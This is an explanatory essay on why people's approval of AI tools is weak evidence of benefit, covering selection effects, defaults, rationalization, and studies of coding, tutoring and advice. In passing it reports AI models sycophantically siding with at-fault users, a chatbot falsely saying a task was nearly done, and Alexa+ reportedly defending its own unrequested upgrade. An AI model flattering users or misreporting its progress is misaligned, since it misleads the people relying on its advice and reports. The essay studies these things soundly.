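Optimism about AI rose by six points among heavy users in four months. Over the same period, heavy users became a smaller share of the public, non-users became a larger share and more negative, and optimism among the public as a whole hardly changed. This is roughly what would happen if the less enthusiastic heavy users had cut back and were now counted in the other groups.

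The poll can't confirm that explanation, because the published tables group people by how much they were using AI at the time of each interview. To find out how many heavy users changed their minds, one would have to compare the spring and summer answers of everyone who was a heavy user in the spring, including any who had since stopped using AI. The six-point rise may also be due to chance. Its margin of error is about seven points, according to a rough calculation that treats the two surveys as separate samples.

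The center does report how individuals changed for the sample as a whole. Among people who took part both times, the share expecting a negative impact fell by 1.4 points, with a confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from a fall of 5.1 points to a rise of 2.3, so there may have been no change. But opposition to new data centers in people's own area rose by about 12 points. The rise was almost the same whether the center compared the two full samples or followed individuals, so a change in who answered can't explain it.

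In the summer survey, heavy users were about three times as likely as non-users to expect a positive impact, but this may partly reflect who chooses to use AI. The Next Web (2026), a technology news site, reports that 60% of US adults who don't use chatbots cite a lack of interest. Many of them may never have tried one, and if so, their opinions aren't evidence of how people feel after use.

The positive figures are low partly because people could choose a middle answer. In the summer, 35% chose "equally positive and negative". Roser (2026), comparing five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that many people take a middle answer when they can. The question was also about the country, not people's own lives.

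### When the keenest users drop out

Selection can also make a system look less useful than it is. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had this problem in its second trial of AI coding tools. Its first trial, in early 2025, had found that the tools slowed experienced developers down. In the second, which began in August 2025, 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, were paid $50 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. They described each task before starting it, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it.

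The developers submitted more than 800 tasks. Among those who had returned from the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. Among the new recruits, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so based on these estimates alone, AI might have made no difference.

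METR thinks the estimates are probably too low, because developers chose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it. Recruitment also became harder, as more developers said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI.

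Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, saving 25% overall. If the developer keeps three of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of a study, AI saves only 10 of the remaining 70 hours, or 14%. Randomly choosing which of the seven remaining tasks to do with AI makes the comparison fair for those seven, but the result still excludes the three that were held back.

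Some developers were also less likely to finish a task when METR didn't allow AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. If developers mostly abandoned the long tasks, the ones they finished without AI would make unaided work look faster than it is, which would also hide some of AI's benefit.

How much benefit the trial missed depends on why developers held tasks back. It could have missed a lot if they correctly judged where AI helps most, but some of them may simply have found work less pleasant without AI. METR had also cut the hourly rate from $150, which probably made people choosier, and it warns that developers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up can be quite unreliable. METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. The trial was missing the people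 and tasks with the most to gain from AI, so the measured benefit probably came out too low, whereas approval came out too high in the example of the 1,000 users because the people who liked the system least were missing.

### Keeping track of everyone

A developer can avoid much of this by following the same people from the start, including those who stop using the system. In the example, that means surveying all 1,000 original users. If the 450 who left can't be reached, the developer can at least count them and report an average of 7.3 "among the 55% who still use it". Including the last rating from each person who left would bring the average back to 6.0, but this assumes that they haven't changed their minds since. Without that assumption, the average for all 1,000 people could be anywhere from about 4.5 to 8.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, depending on what the missing users now think.

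It also helps to ask people why they left. Someone who used an assistant to learn bookkeeping may stop because she has learned it, which is a success for the assistant. Another person may have been happy with it but found a better one. A developer who counted everyone who left as dissatisfied would therefore underestimate approval, while one who ignored them would overestimate it.

Randomizing access addresses the bias that arises when people choose whether to start or stop using AI. An employer can choose by lot which staff get a licence, or which staff lose one, and then compare everyone in the two groups, including people who had a licence and never used it. Records of ordinary use are cheaper to collect and cover far more people, but they typically suffer from selection effects, as METR (2026) noted in a later report on a survey of AI use.

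Random assignment only works with people who agree to it, though. For its next studies, METR is considering higher pay, shorter and more intensive experiments, and fixed tasks that developers don't choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers would then have less reason to keep particular tasks out of the study, but METR expects that even more of the keenest AI users would decline to take part.

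The number of people who leave is informative only if leaving is easy. When an employer builds an assistant into the office worker's email software and expects her to use it, nobody in her office will give it up, whatever they think of it. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), a poll from October, 35% of people with an unfavorable view of AI said they used it anyway. Others may not know they are using it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 10% of US adults weren't sure whether they ever read the AI summaries above search results. Continued use is poor evidence of approval in such cases. Ratings are free of one of the distortions, though, because the unhappy users stay and their scores still lower the average. If everyone in the worker's office answers the same survey twice and the average goes up, at least some of them have come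 to rate the assistant more highly.

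## How familiarity, defaults and rationalization raise approval

The same people may rate an assistant more highly after a month because it has become familiar, because giving it up would now feel like a loss, or because their employer has installed it for good and they would rather think well of it. Psychologists and economists have documented all three causes, mostly with things other than AI. These causes can raise approval of a poor system almost as easily as approval of a good one, so a higher rating may not mean that people have learned the assistant is useful.

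### Familiarity

People tend to like something more after encountering it repeatedly, even when they gain nothing from it. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. In 1968 Robert Zajonc showed students made-up words that he said were Turkish, characters resembling Chinese ones, and photographs of strangers, some once or twice and others up to 25 times. The students then guessed how good the meaning of each word or character was and how much they would like each stranger. They tended to answer more favorably about items they had seen more often, although seeing the made-up words repeatedly couldn't teach them what the words meant.

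The effect is reliable but modest. When Robert Bornstein reviewed more than 200 such experiments in 1989, the average correlation between exposure and liking was 0.26, so exposure accounted for about 7% of the variation in liking. In a later review, Montoya and colleagues (2017) found that liking rises at first and then declines as exposure continues, perhaps because people get bored.

The office worker sees her assistant's icon and reads its stock phrases dozens of times a day, so familiarity may add a little to her rating. But unlike Zajonc's made-up words, an assistant can disappoint its user, for example by getting a figure wrong in an email to a client. Forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues showed that people can become less willing to use a model as they become more familiar with it. Familiarity probably matters most when users can't easily tell how well a system performs.

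Habituation, a weakening response to something repeated, can also raise ratings by reducing annoyance. A pop-up that irritated the worker in her first week may hardly bother her by the fourth. That is an improvement for her, but she is no better off than if the pop-up had never existed.

### Having it already

Status quo bias is a tendency to favor whatever is already in place. Samuelson and Zeckhauser, who named it in 1988, asked people to imagine inheriting a large sum and choosing how to invest it. Some participants read that most of the money was already in one of the investments, and that moving it would cost practically nothing. An investment tended to be more popular when it already held most of the money. They also found this tendency at Harvard University, where long-serving staff were less likely than new colleagues to choose recently introduced health plans. The Harvard staff may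 have had good reasons to keep their old plans, such as a doctor they liked, but the experiment's participants had no past experience with the imaginary inheritance to give them such reasons.

The endowment effect is the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave some participants coffee mugs and asked how much money they would accept for them. They asked other participants, who had no mug, how much money they would find as attractive as a mug. Both groups were choosing between a mug and cash, yet the typical owner wanted $7.12 and the typical non-owner $3.12. The owners had had their mugs for only a few minutes, too little time to learn much about them. The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size.

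Economists dispute how general this effect is. List (2003) found little or no endowment effect among experienced traders of sports memorabilia, and the gap disappeared when Plott and Zeiler (2005) gave participants practice with the pricing procedure and kept their answers anonymous. But few office workers have practice in pricing an AI licence. If the worker valued her assistant as the mug owners valued their mugs, she might want more than twice as much to give it up as she thought it was worth before she had it. That would inflate her willingness to accept. The same effect may also help explain why most respondents in the Government Digital Service trial didn't want to go back to working without Copilot.

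### Doing nothing

A person can also keep a system without forming any view of it. People tend to keep whichever option applies if they do nothing, which is called the default effect. The best-known evidence for it comes from retirement saving. Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large US company that changed how new employees joined its 401(k), a workplace savings plan with tax advantages. Until April 1998, employees had to sign up. From then on, the company enrolled new employees unless they opted out. By June 1999, 86% of those hired under the new rule were in the plan, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it, even though the earlier group had been at the company longer.

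If the two groups were otherwise alike, about 49% of employees join on their own, 14% opt out when the company enrolls them, and the remaining 37% follow the default. An executive who looked only at the new hires would see 86% participation and might conclude that nearly everyone wanted to be in the plan.

The default also affected how much people saved. The company set the default contribution at 3% of pay, and about three-quarters of the participants hired under automatic enrollment contributed exactly that. Among participants hired in the year before, only about one in eight did. Some people therefore saved less than they would have chosen to without the default.

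Defaults seem to sway people more than money does. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools*, a review from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that automatic enrollment raises participation much more than employer matching contributions do. But defaults can lose much of their effect over time. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) followed savers in nine 401(k) plans, many of whom left their employers, withdrew their balances or opted out of automatic increases. After accounting for this, they estimated that automatic enrollment raised long-run saving by only 0.6% of income, so first-year participation was a poor guide to the lasting effect.

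People can have good reasons to keep a default. Employees may reasonably take it as a recommendation, or decide that choosing for themselves isn't worth the time. A default can also lead people to try a feature they would never have looked for and find it useful. But continued use looks the same whether people have tried the feature and liked it or have never thought about it.

### Choosing and explaining

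When people do make an active choice, the choice may change what they like. Jack Brehm tested this in 1956 by asking women to rate household appliances, letting each choose one of two to take home, and then asking for new ratings. On average, the women rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists generally explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts, such as "I chose the toaster" and "the lamp was just as good". The women could reduce their discomfort by thinking better of the toaster.

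Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that the same pattern can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose a woman's real liking is 6 for the toaster and 5 for the lamp, but her ratings vary a little with her mood, and she first rates both 5.5. She chooses the toaster because she prefers it, although her ratings missed this. Her second ratings are more likely to be close to 6 and 5, so the toaster appears to have gained half a point and the lamp to have lost half a point.

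An experimenter can check for this by having a second group rate everything twice before choosing. Any gap between their two sets of ratings can't result from a choice they haven't made yet. Chen and Risen found such a gap, and researchers who have since subtracted it have generally found that a smaller effect of choosing remains. Alós-Ferrer and Shi, in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the mathematical proof behind the objection was incorrect as stated, although a version of it can be recovered. They also noted that the pattern appears when people choose without knowing which option is which, in which case the choice can't reveal a hidden preference.

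Explaining a choice seems to strengthen the effect. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (2018), Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues asked people for their political views and then secretly altered some of their answers. Participants corrected only half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues a week later, their attitudes had shifted, and the shift was considerably larger among those asked to argue for the views they supposedly held. The result held up in a second experiment with 232 people. Chen and Risen's objection is much weaker here because the researchers made up the altered answers.

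These results are relevant to employers because staff who volunteer for an AI licence may want to justify that choice. If an employer then asks them to write about how the assistant has helped, writing about it may strengthen the approval that the employer is trying to measure.

### The day a change takes effect

Rationalization means thinking better of a situation because one is in it, without new evidence that it is good. This should be possible even before people have had time to learn much, so Laurin, a psychologist at the University of British Columbia, looked at the days just before and after a change took effect. *Inaugurating Rationalization* (Laurin, 2018) reports the results, and Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the sample sizes.

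Laurin surveyed 29 San Francisco residents just before a ban on selling plastic water bottles took effect and 50 the following week. The second group viewed the ban more favorably. This is weak evidence by itself, because the groups were small, contained different people and were recruited through Facebook.

The second study was about a ban on smoking in Ontario's parks and on its restaurant patios. Smokers first reported how much of their smoking they did in these places. Laurin then questioned 127 of them again two days before the ban and 121 of them two days after it. Those who answered after the ban remembered doing less of their smoking in the places it covered than they had first reported, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*. Those who answered just before it did not change their reports. Laurin measured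 memories rather than attitudes to the ban, so the study is evidence that smokers played down how much the ban would affect them, but it doesn't show that they came to like it.

The largest study followed 621 Americans before and after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In the three days after it, they were nearly twice as likely to have become more positive about his presidency as to have become more negative. The shift also appeared among people who had preferred another candidate, disapproved of his performance at the inauguration, or said they had learned nothing new, so good news about him is unlikely to explain it. However, the ratio doesn't measure how far people's views moved, and a good many became more negative. Rationalization also didn't keep Trump's approval up for long. In Gallup's polls, it fell from 45% in the first days to below 40% by that summer.

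People seem to rationalize mainly what they think they can't avoid. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told 76 students that experts favored lower speed limits in cities. One group read nothing more. A second group also read that the government would definitely lower the limits, and a third read that it would do so if officials voted for the change, which they probably would. Compared with the first group, students told the change was certain favored it more, and students told it depended on a vote favored it less, though this second difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Both differences came from students who drove often. In a second study, 258 Americans read about a ban on using phones while driving. Their responses showed the same pattern when the ban was planned for the United States, but not when it was planned for India.

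Both studies had only about 25 to 32 people per group, but nobody had yet driven under the new rules, so experience can't explain the differences. If the same happens with software, staff may exaggerate their objections to an AI assistant while they think they might still stop it, then drop some of those objections once the decision is final. Approval would then rise partly because it started artificially low.

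### Stockholm's congestion charge

Laurin followed people for days, but the data on Stockholm's congestion charge cover several years and include good measurements of its effects. In January 2006 the city began a trial that charged drivers to cross a line around its center, with a referendum planned for September. Traffic across the line fell by about 22% and congestion by 30–50%. Eliasson (2014), in *The Stockholm congestion pricing syndrome*, compared six surveys that asked people how they would vote on the charge.

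| Survey | Stage | Would vote yes (excluding "don't know") |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Charge planned | 43% |
| 2005 | Just before the trial | 34% |
| 2006 | Four months into the trial | 53% |
| 2007 | Charge back after the referendum | 65% |
| 2010 | Charge established | 67% |
| 2011 | Charge established | 68% |

Most commentators thought people changed their minds because they saw the benefits, and the evidence partly supports this. Traffic fell much more than anyone in the public debate had expected, and the share of residents who believed in the benefits rose when the trial began. In every survey, people who thought the charge had large benefits were far more likely to support it. Some residents also learned that the overcrowded trains and technical failures they had feared didn't happen.

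But belief in the benefits rose only a little in 2006, and by 2010 it had fallen back to about its 2004 level, while support stayed high. Support also grew among people who disagreed about how much the charge had helped. From its lowest point to its peak, support rose from 63% to 90% among those who saw large benefits and from 35% to 77% among those who saw some, and it more than tripled among those who saw none. Among drivers who often paid the charge, it rose from 15% to 53%.

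Eliasson concludes that belief in the benefits can't have been the main cause. Status quo bias would fit the data better. Before the trial, drivers were asked to give up money to save time, and they gave the money more weight. Once the charge was in place, abolishing it would have meant giving up the time saved. The share of newspaper articles favorable to the charge also rose from 3% to 42%, and the political parties came to support it. Eliasson suggests that people also came to see the charge more as an environmental measure and less as a tax.

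However, the comparison between groups is weaker than it looks, because each survey questioned different people and residents could move from one group to another. A driver might have come to support the charge in 2006 because the roads were clearer, then forgotten by 2011 how bad the traffic used to be and told the researchers that the charge had no effect. She would count as a supporter who saw no benefit, even though the clearer roads had changed her mind. Eliasson's own data suggest that people did forget a great deal. In 2006, 29% of respondents said they had become more positive about the charge that year, but a year later only 13% remembered doing so. Private car trips across the line fell by around 30%, while the changes drivers reported added up to only 5–10%.

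Forgetting doesn't easily explain why support jumped 19 percentage points between 2005 and 2006, when the change was still recent. But the 2005 figure was unusually low, after the city's mayor had broken a promise not to introduce the charge and the press had been overwhelmingly hostile. Support in 2006 was only ten points higher than in 2004.

Gothenburg, which introduced a congestion charge in January 2013, provides a better test. Börjesson, Eliasson and Hamilton (2016), in *Why experience changes attitudes to congestion pricing*, surveyed residents by post before and after the charge began to estimate how much each possible cause had contributed to the rise in support. They attributed most of the rise to status quo bias and none of it to larger-than-expected benefits. Even after this rise, a majority of Gothenburg's voters rejected the charge in a 2014 referendum.

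Traffic in Stockholm did fall, so none of this makes the charges a bad policy. But residents came to support them largely for reasons that would have applied almost as well if the charges had reduced traffic much less.

### AI that is on by default

Something similar may have happened with AI in the Firefox browser. Many users objected when Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, the new chief executive of Firefox's maker, Mozilla, talked about adding AI to it. Mozilla responded by building a setting that turns off some or all of the AI features. Enzor-DeMeo (2026) reports in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that in the months after the setting launched, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features.

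Some 96% of users changed nothing, but we don't know how many of them ever opened the setting or used any of the features. The figure therefore doesn't establish that the protesters were a small minority, or that people who had feared the features found them useful or at least harmless. Some of the strongest objectors may also have left for another browser. At the company that Madrian and Shea studied, one group had started outside the plan, so we could separate people who wanted to be in it from those who merely followed the default. Mozilla's figures include no such group, so the share of users who would have turned the AI features on for themselves could be anywhere from almost none to almost all of the 96%. Mozilla could find out by leaving the features off for a random group of new users, telling them where the setting is, and counting how many switch them on.

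Differences between features are more informative than the overall rate. Enzor-DeMeo writes that most people found translation valuable and that users were more likely to turn off features that felt closer to generative AI. If everyone had followed the default, all the features would have stayed on equally often. So at least some users were judging the features, although they may have been reacting to the idea of generative AI rather than to how well it worked.

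Low opt-out rates mean even less when opting out is difficult. In January 2026 Amazon began moving Prime subscribers to Alexa+, a new AI version of its voice assistant, without asking them first. Android Authority's *Amazon is forcibly upgrading Prime members to Alexa Plus* (2026) reports that they could return to the old version with a voice command. TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning* reports that some users complained the command didn't work reliably, and a few said Alexa+ responded by defending the upgrade. The complaints came from an online forum, so they don't show how common the problem was.

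### Telling learning from adjustment

The timing of a rise in approval can help an employer understand why staff have warmed to an assistant. Rationalization can begin as soon as the change is certain, before anyone has used the assistant, but people need to try it on a reasonable number of tasks to learn how well it works. If ratings jump on the day the employer announces that the assistant is permanent, staff have probably not learned anything about its quality. A gradual rise is harder to interpret, because familiarity and knowledge of the assistant's quality both build gradually. The employer could compare people who had the assistant for the same month but used it for different amounts of real work, though keener people would probably use it more.

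Approval that comes from learning should also depend on results. If the assistant is good at summarizing meetings and bad at drafting contracts, approval should rise among staff who mostly summarize meetings and fall among those who mostly draft contracts. If it rises equally in both groups, adjustment becomes the more likely explanation. In Stockholm, support for the congestion charge grew in much the same way among drivers who paid often and residents with no car, which is one reason to doubt that its effects on their own lives changed their minds.

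The most direct test is whether approval also rises for a system that the employer knows is worse than what it replaced. Suppose the employer randomly assigns some staff to the current assistant and others to an old version that makes their work slower and less accurate than having no assistant. After a month, ratings have risen by 1.5 points for the current assistant and by 1 point for the old one. Staff therefore raise their ratings by about 1 point even for an assistant that makes their work worse, and only the remaining half a point depends on which assistant they got. If ratings of the old version had fallen instead, the employer could trust the rise for the current one much more.

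A weakness of this test is that the old version might have benefits the employer didn't measure, such as making dull work less lonely. Staff who liked it more after a month could then have discovered a real benefit. To find out, the employer would have to ask them what they liked about it and check whether their answers described anything the assistant had done.

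## Whether users can tell what the system did for them

Suppose the office worker approves of her assistant because of what she has concluded from a month of using it. Her conclusions could still be wrong. She can see that it summarized a long meeting in ten seconds, but she may not know whether it left out something important, or whether checking the summary took longer than writing one herself would have. How well users can judge such things depends largely on what they use AI for.

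### Experience goods and credence goods

In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson pointed out that buyers can judge some goods before they pay, such as a dress by its style, but have to try others, such as canned tuna. He called the second kind experience goods. Three years later Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, whose quality an ordinary buyer can't judge even after use. Their example was the removal of an appendix, after which the patient feels much the same whether or not the appendix was diseased.

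People who recommend a brand of tuna after eating it know how it tastes. A patient may recommend her surgeon just as warmly because the staff were kind and the scar healed well, but she can't tell from either whether she needed the operation.

The same chatbot can supply goods whose quality users can judge soon after use and goods whose quality they may never be able to judge. A programmer who asks for a script to rename 500 files finds out within seconds whether it works. Someone who asks whether a mole looks dangerous, whether a lease is safe to sign or whether to leave a partner may wait years to find out if the advice was good, and may never learn how the other choice would have turned out. Many uses combine the two. The script might work today but contain a security flaw that nobody notices until an attacker exploits it.

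A programmer who can easily check an AI's output may still find it hard to tell how much the AI helped, because she can't see how long she would have taken without it.

### Sixteen developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran METR's first trial of AI coding tools to estimate this. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. Most of these projects were large, averaging over a million lines of code. The developers listed tasks their projects needed, such as bug fixes, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude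 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and recorded their own times. The researchers calculated

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1

and adjusted it for how hard the tasks were. The result was 0.19, meaning that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. After the trial, they believed that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were even further off: 34 economists predicted a cut of 39%, and 54 machine-learning experts a cut of 38%.

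These were early-2025 tools, and the developers knew their code so well that AI had less to add. Becker and colleagues note that people working on small new projects or unfamiliar code might have saved a lot of time even with those tools. METR (2026) believes that later tools probably do speed developers up, so the slowdown may be out of date. The more lasting finding is that the developers' beliefs were 39 percentage points away from the measured effect and had barely changed after they used the tools.

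The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time that tasks actually took, where 1 would be a perfect match, so they could generally tell long tasks from short ones. But they were wrong about whether AI made the tasks faster or slower.

The developers could have missed the slowdown partly because each did only about 15 tasks, roughly eight with AI and seven without. Suppose one developer's tasks took two hours on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely they vary) of an hour and a half. By chance alone, her average times with and without AI would typically differ by about 47 minutes (1.5 × √(1/8 + 1/7) ≈ 0.78 hours). A 19% slowdown adds only 23 minutes to a two-hour task, so she could miss it even if she studied her own records carefully.

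Noise can't be the whole explanation, since it should have made some developers too pessimistic about AI and others too optimistic. But they expected AI to save them time before the trial began, and such noisy experience gives people little reason to change their minds. If so, they mostly reported after the trial what they had believed before it.

### Effort and time

The work may also have felt quicker because it was easier. Some of METR's developers said working with AI took less effort. Screen recordings showed that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and a larger share prompting the AI, reading its output, waiting for it and doing nothing visible.

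Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, found the same split between effort and time in much smaller tasks, such as naming ten Olympic medalists or summarizing an article. They asked 401 people to predict how long such tasks would take, and had 836 people do them, either alone or with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The predictions for working alone were accurate on average, but the tasks took almost a minute longer with AI than people had predicted. AI saved about 26 seconds on the harder tasks and no measurable time on the easy ones, yet people who used it rated their mental effort 0.6 points lower on a seven-point scale.

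These were predictions, so the experiment didn't test what people believe after doing a task with AI. But people who used AI often were no better at predicting than people who rarely used it. If ordinary use taught people how much time AI saves, the frequent users should have done better.

I doubt the office worker would care much about the missing minute. If she finishes at the same time as before but less tired, she is better off, and her approval may be a good guide to that. Her employer would be mistaken only in treating her approval as evidence of time saved.

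Users can also underestimate what AI does for them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. In that trial, freelance programmers finished a standard task 56% faster with the assistant but estimated their gain at about 35%. The 26 minutes a day that users reported saving in the Government Digital Service trial could therefore be too high or too low.

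People who report gains from AI are also unclear about what counts as a gain. In early 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median answer was that AI made them three times as fast. When METR asked in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. Both answers could be right, because people use AI for jobs they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week without needing one. METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made their estimates more accurate, or it may have led them to overcorrect.

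Some of the burden also falls on other people. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites activity records from 22,000 developers in which individuals' gains persisted, but time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. The records come from ordinary work rather than an experiment, so AI may not have caused all of the growth. Still, a developer could truthfully report that she writes code faster without knowing how long her colleagues spend checking it.

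### What students think they have learned

A student who does her homework with a chatbot can see that she got the answers right, but it is harder for her to see how much of it she could do alone. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students to three groups. In practice sessions, one group could use GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. Another could use GPT Tutor, whose instructions included teachers' advice and aimed to protect learning. A control group had only its notes and textbook. All three groups then took an exam without any help.

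Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the control group on the practice problems, and those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. The GPT Base group then scored 17% lower than the control group on the exam, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the control group. Many students had asked GPT Base for solutions and copied them. According to the working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, these students did not think they had learned less or performed worse afterward.

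The students' mistake is easy to make, because they had solved more practice problems, and in ordinary studying that is a decent sign of learning. With GPT Base, solving more problems was no longer a good sign of learning, but the practice felt no less successful. A school would have been misled if it had asked students whether the chatbot was helping them learn, or if it had looked only at practice scores.

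Students do not always get this wrong. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Half could use AI, mostly ChatGPT. All took one test straight afterwards and another about a week later, both without AI. Access to AI raised scores by 7.2 percentage points on the first test and 3.9 on the second. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) also reports a benefit to learning, though instructors had designed that AI to help students learn.

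Contractor and Reyes then asked the students how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their score on the second test. Students who had been allowed AI said 3.0 points on average, close to the measured 3.9. Students who had not been allowed it guessed 25.5. A defender of acceptance after use would hope for this result, because the students who had experience with the tool in this task were nearly right and those who didn't were far too optimistic.

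I would put more weight on the difference between the groups than on the near-perfect match. The second test had ten questions, so 3.9 points is less than half a question. No student could have noticed a gain that small, and anyone who answered "no difference" was nearly right even if she was guessing. The students were also far off on other estimates. They thought they had got about 37% of the questions right when they had got 51%, and those with access to AI thought it had helped their classmates by 11 points. But having access seems to have corrected a large overestimate for most of them. It lowered their view of what AI could do for their scores, so a developer who looked only for rising approval would have missed that users had learned something true.

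Experts can check people's ratings of individual answers more directly, by judging whether each answer is correct. In *Unreflected Acceptance*, Krupp, Steinert and colleagues (2024) gave 27 German university students physics problems to solve with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's. The researchers had deliberately picked problems that ChatGPT could not solve directly. Students rated 47% of its answers as good, but physicists judged only about 22% correct.

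The students could tell correct answers from wrong ones to some extent. They rated 91% of the correct answers as good, and the published figures imply that they did the same for about 34% of the wrong ones. A good rating therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.91/0.34, or about 2.7, which raises the probability that an answer is correct from 22% to 43%, so more than half of the answers they rated good were wrong. If the students had been equally discerning about a model that is right 90% of the time, 96% of the answers they rated good would have been correct, but almost entirely because the model was usually right.

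### Advice about a quarrel

Physics problems have an answer key, whereas advice about a quarrel is much closer to a pure credence good, something whose quality users can't judge even after using it. People may be especially bad at noticing when such advice is sycophantic, that is, when the AI flatters or agrees with them at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested this in two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from an online forum, where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Some then read an AI response that sided with the poster, and others read one that agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds of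 conversation. The researchers randomly assigned each person a version instructed to treat their actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

| After talking about their own conflict | Flattering model compared with critical model |
|---|---|
| How far people thought they were in the right | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | 10% lower |
| Rating of the responses' quality | 9% higher |
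| Likelihood of using the model again for similar questions | 13% higher |

In the first experiment, people had the same preferences, and their judgments shifted more. Those who read the flattering response thought they were 62% more in the right, in disputes where the forum had judged them to be in the wrong.

These results don't establish that people prefer flattery to honest advice, because no participant talked to an honest adviser. The critical model condemned people whatever they had done, so it was sensible to mark it down for that. There was also no neutral version, so we can't tell how much of the shift came from flattery and how much from criticism. The conflicts in the second experiment were ambiguous by design, so some of the people who refused to apologize may have been right. Nobody checked what happened to the relationships afterwards.

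Because participants were randomly assigned, the two groups brought similar conflicts and were, on average, about equally at fault. Yet they came away with different views of how far they were in the right, so something other than the facts of the case must have influenced at least one group. Few participants seem to have noticed, since they described the flattering model as "objective" and "fair" about as often as the critical one. The percentages also imply that even the critical model's responses averaged around 5 out of 7 for quality. A developer who had only the ratings could tell that users liked both models, but not that the models gave opposite advice.

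Real systems can take the user's side without being told to. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 AI models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 2,000 forum posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault. On average, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases. Training on user approval may be part of the reason.

### Feeling more capable

Experiments like these last minutes or weeks, and people who use a chatbot every day might learn to recognize its flattery. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. Between April and July 2025, they collected video diaries from the participants and interviewed each of them for about two hours at home or at work. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, paid for the study.

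Most participants said AI had increased their agency, by which the researchers mean the ability to take meaningful action in the world. That feeling mattered more to them than the chatbots' mistakes. A business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot for a presentation to investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using it, and credited AI with helping her recognize spiritual abuse and leave a cult. She felt it had taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%.

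The participants in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues often gave up on a model after seeing it err. Rhonda's reaction isn't obviously less rational than theirs. If a chatbot really helped her out of a cult, a ruined evening is a small price. (The researchers had recruited daily users, of course, so anyone who had given up after a bad evening was missing.)

How hard it is to tell whether users are right about the benefits depends on the claim. One man photographed a broken door, learned the name of the missing part and fixed the door. His account is believable without a controlled trial. A woman in Singapore credited AI with her higher pay and her colleagues' respect, but she might have earned both anyway as she gained experience. Another woman said that AI had reversed her prediabetes. A blood test can confirm that the condition is gone, but it can't show whether she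 would still have it if she had asked a friend for diet advice instead. No test can measure how much of their potential someone has fulfilled.

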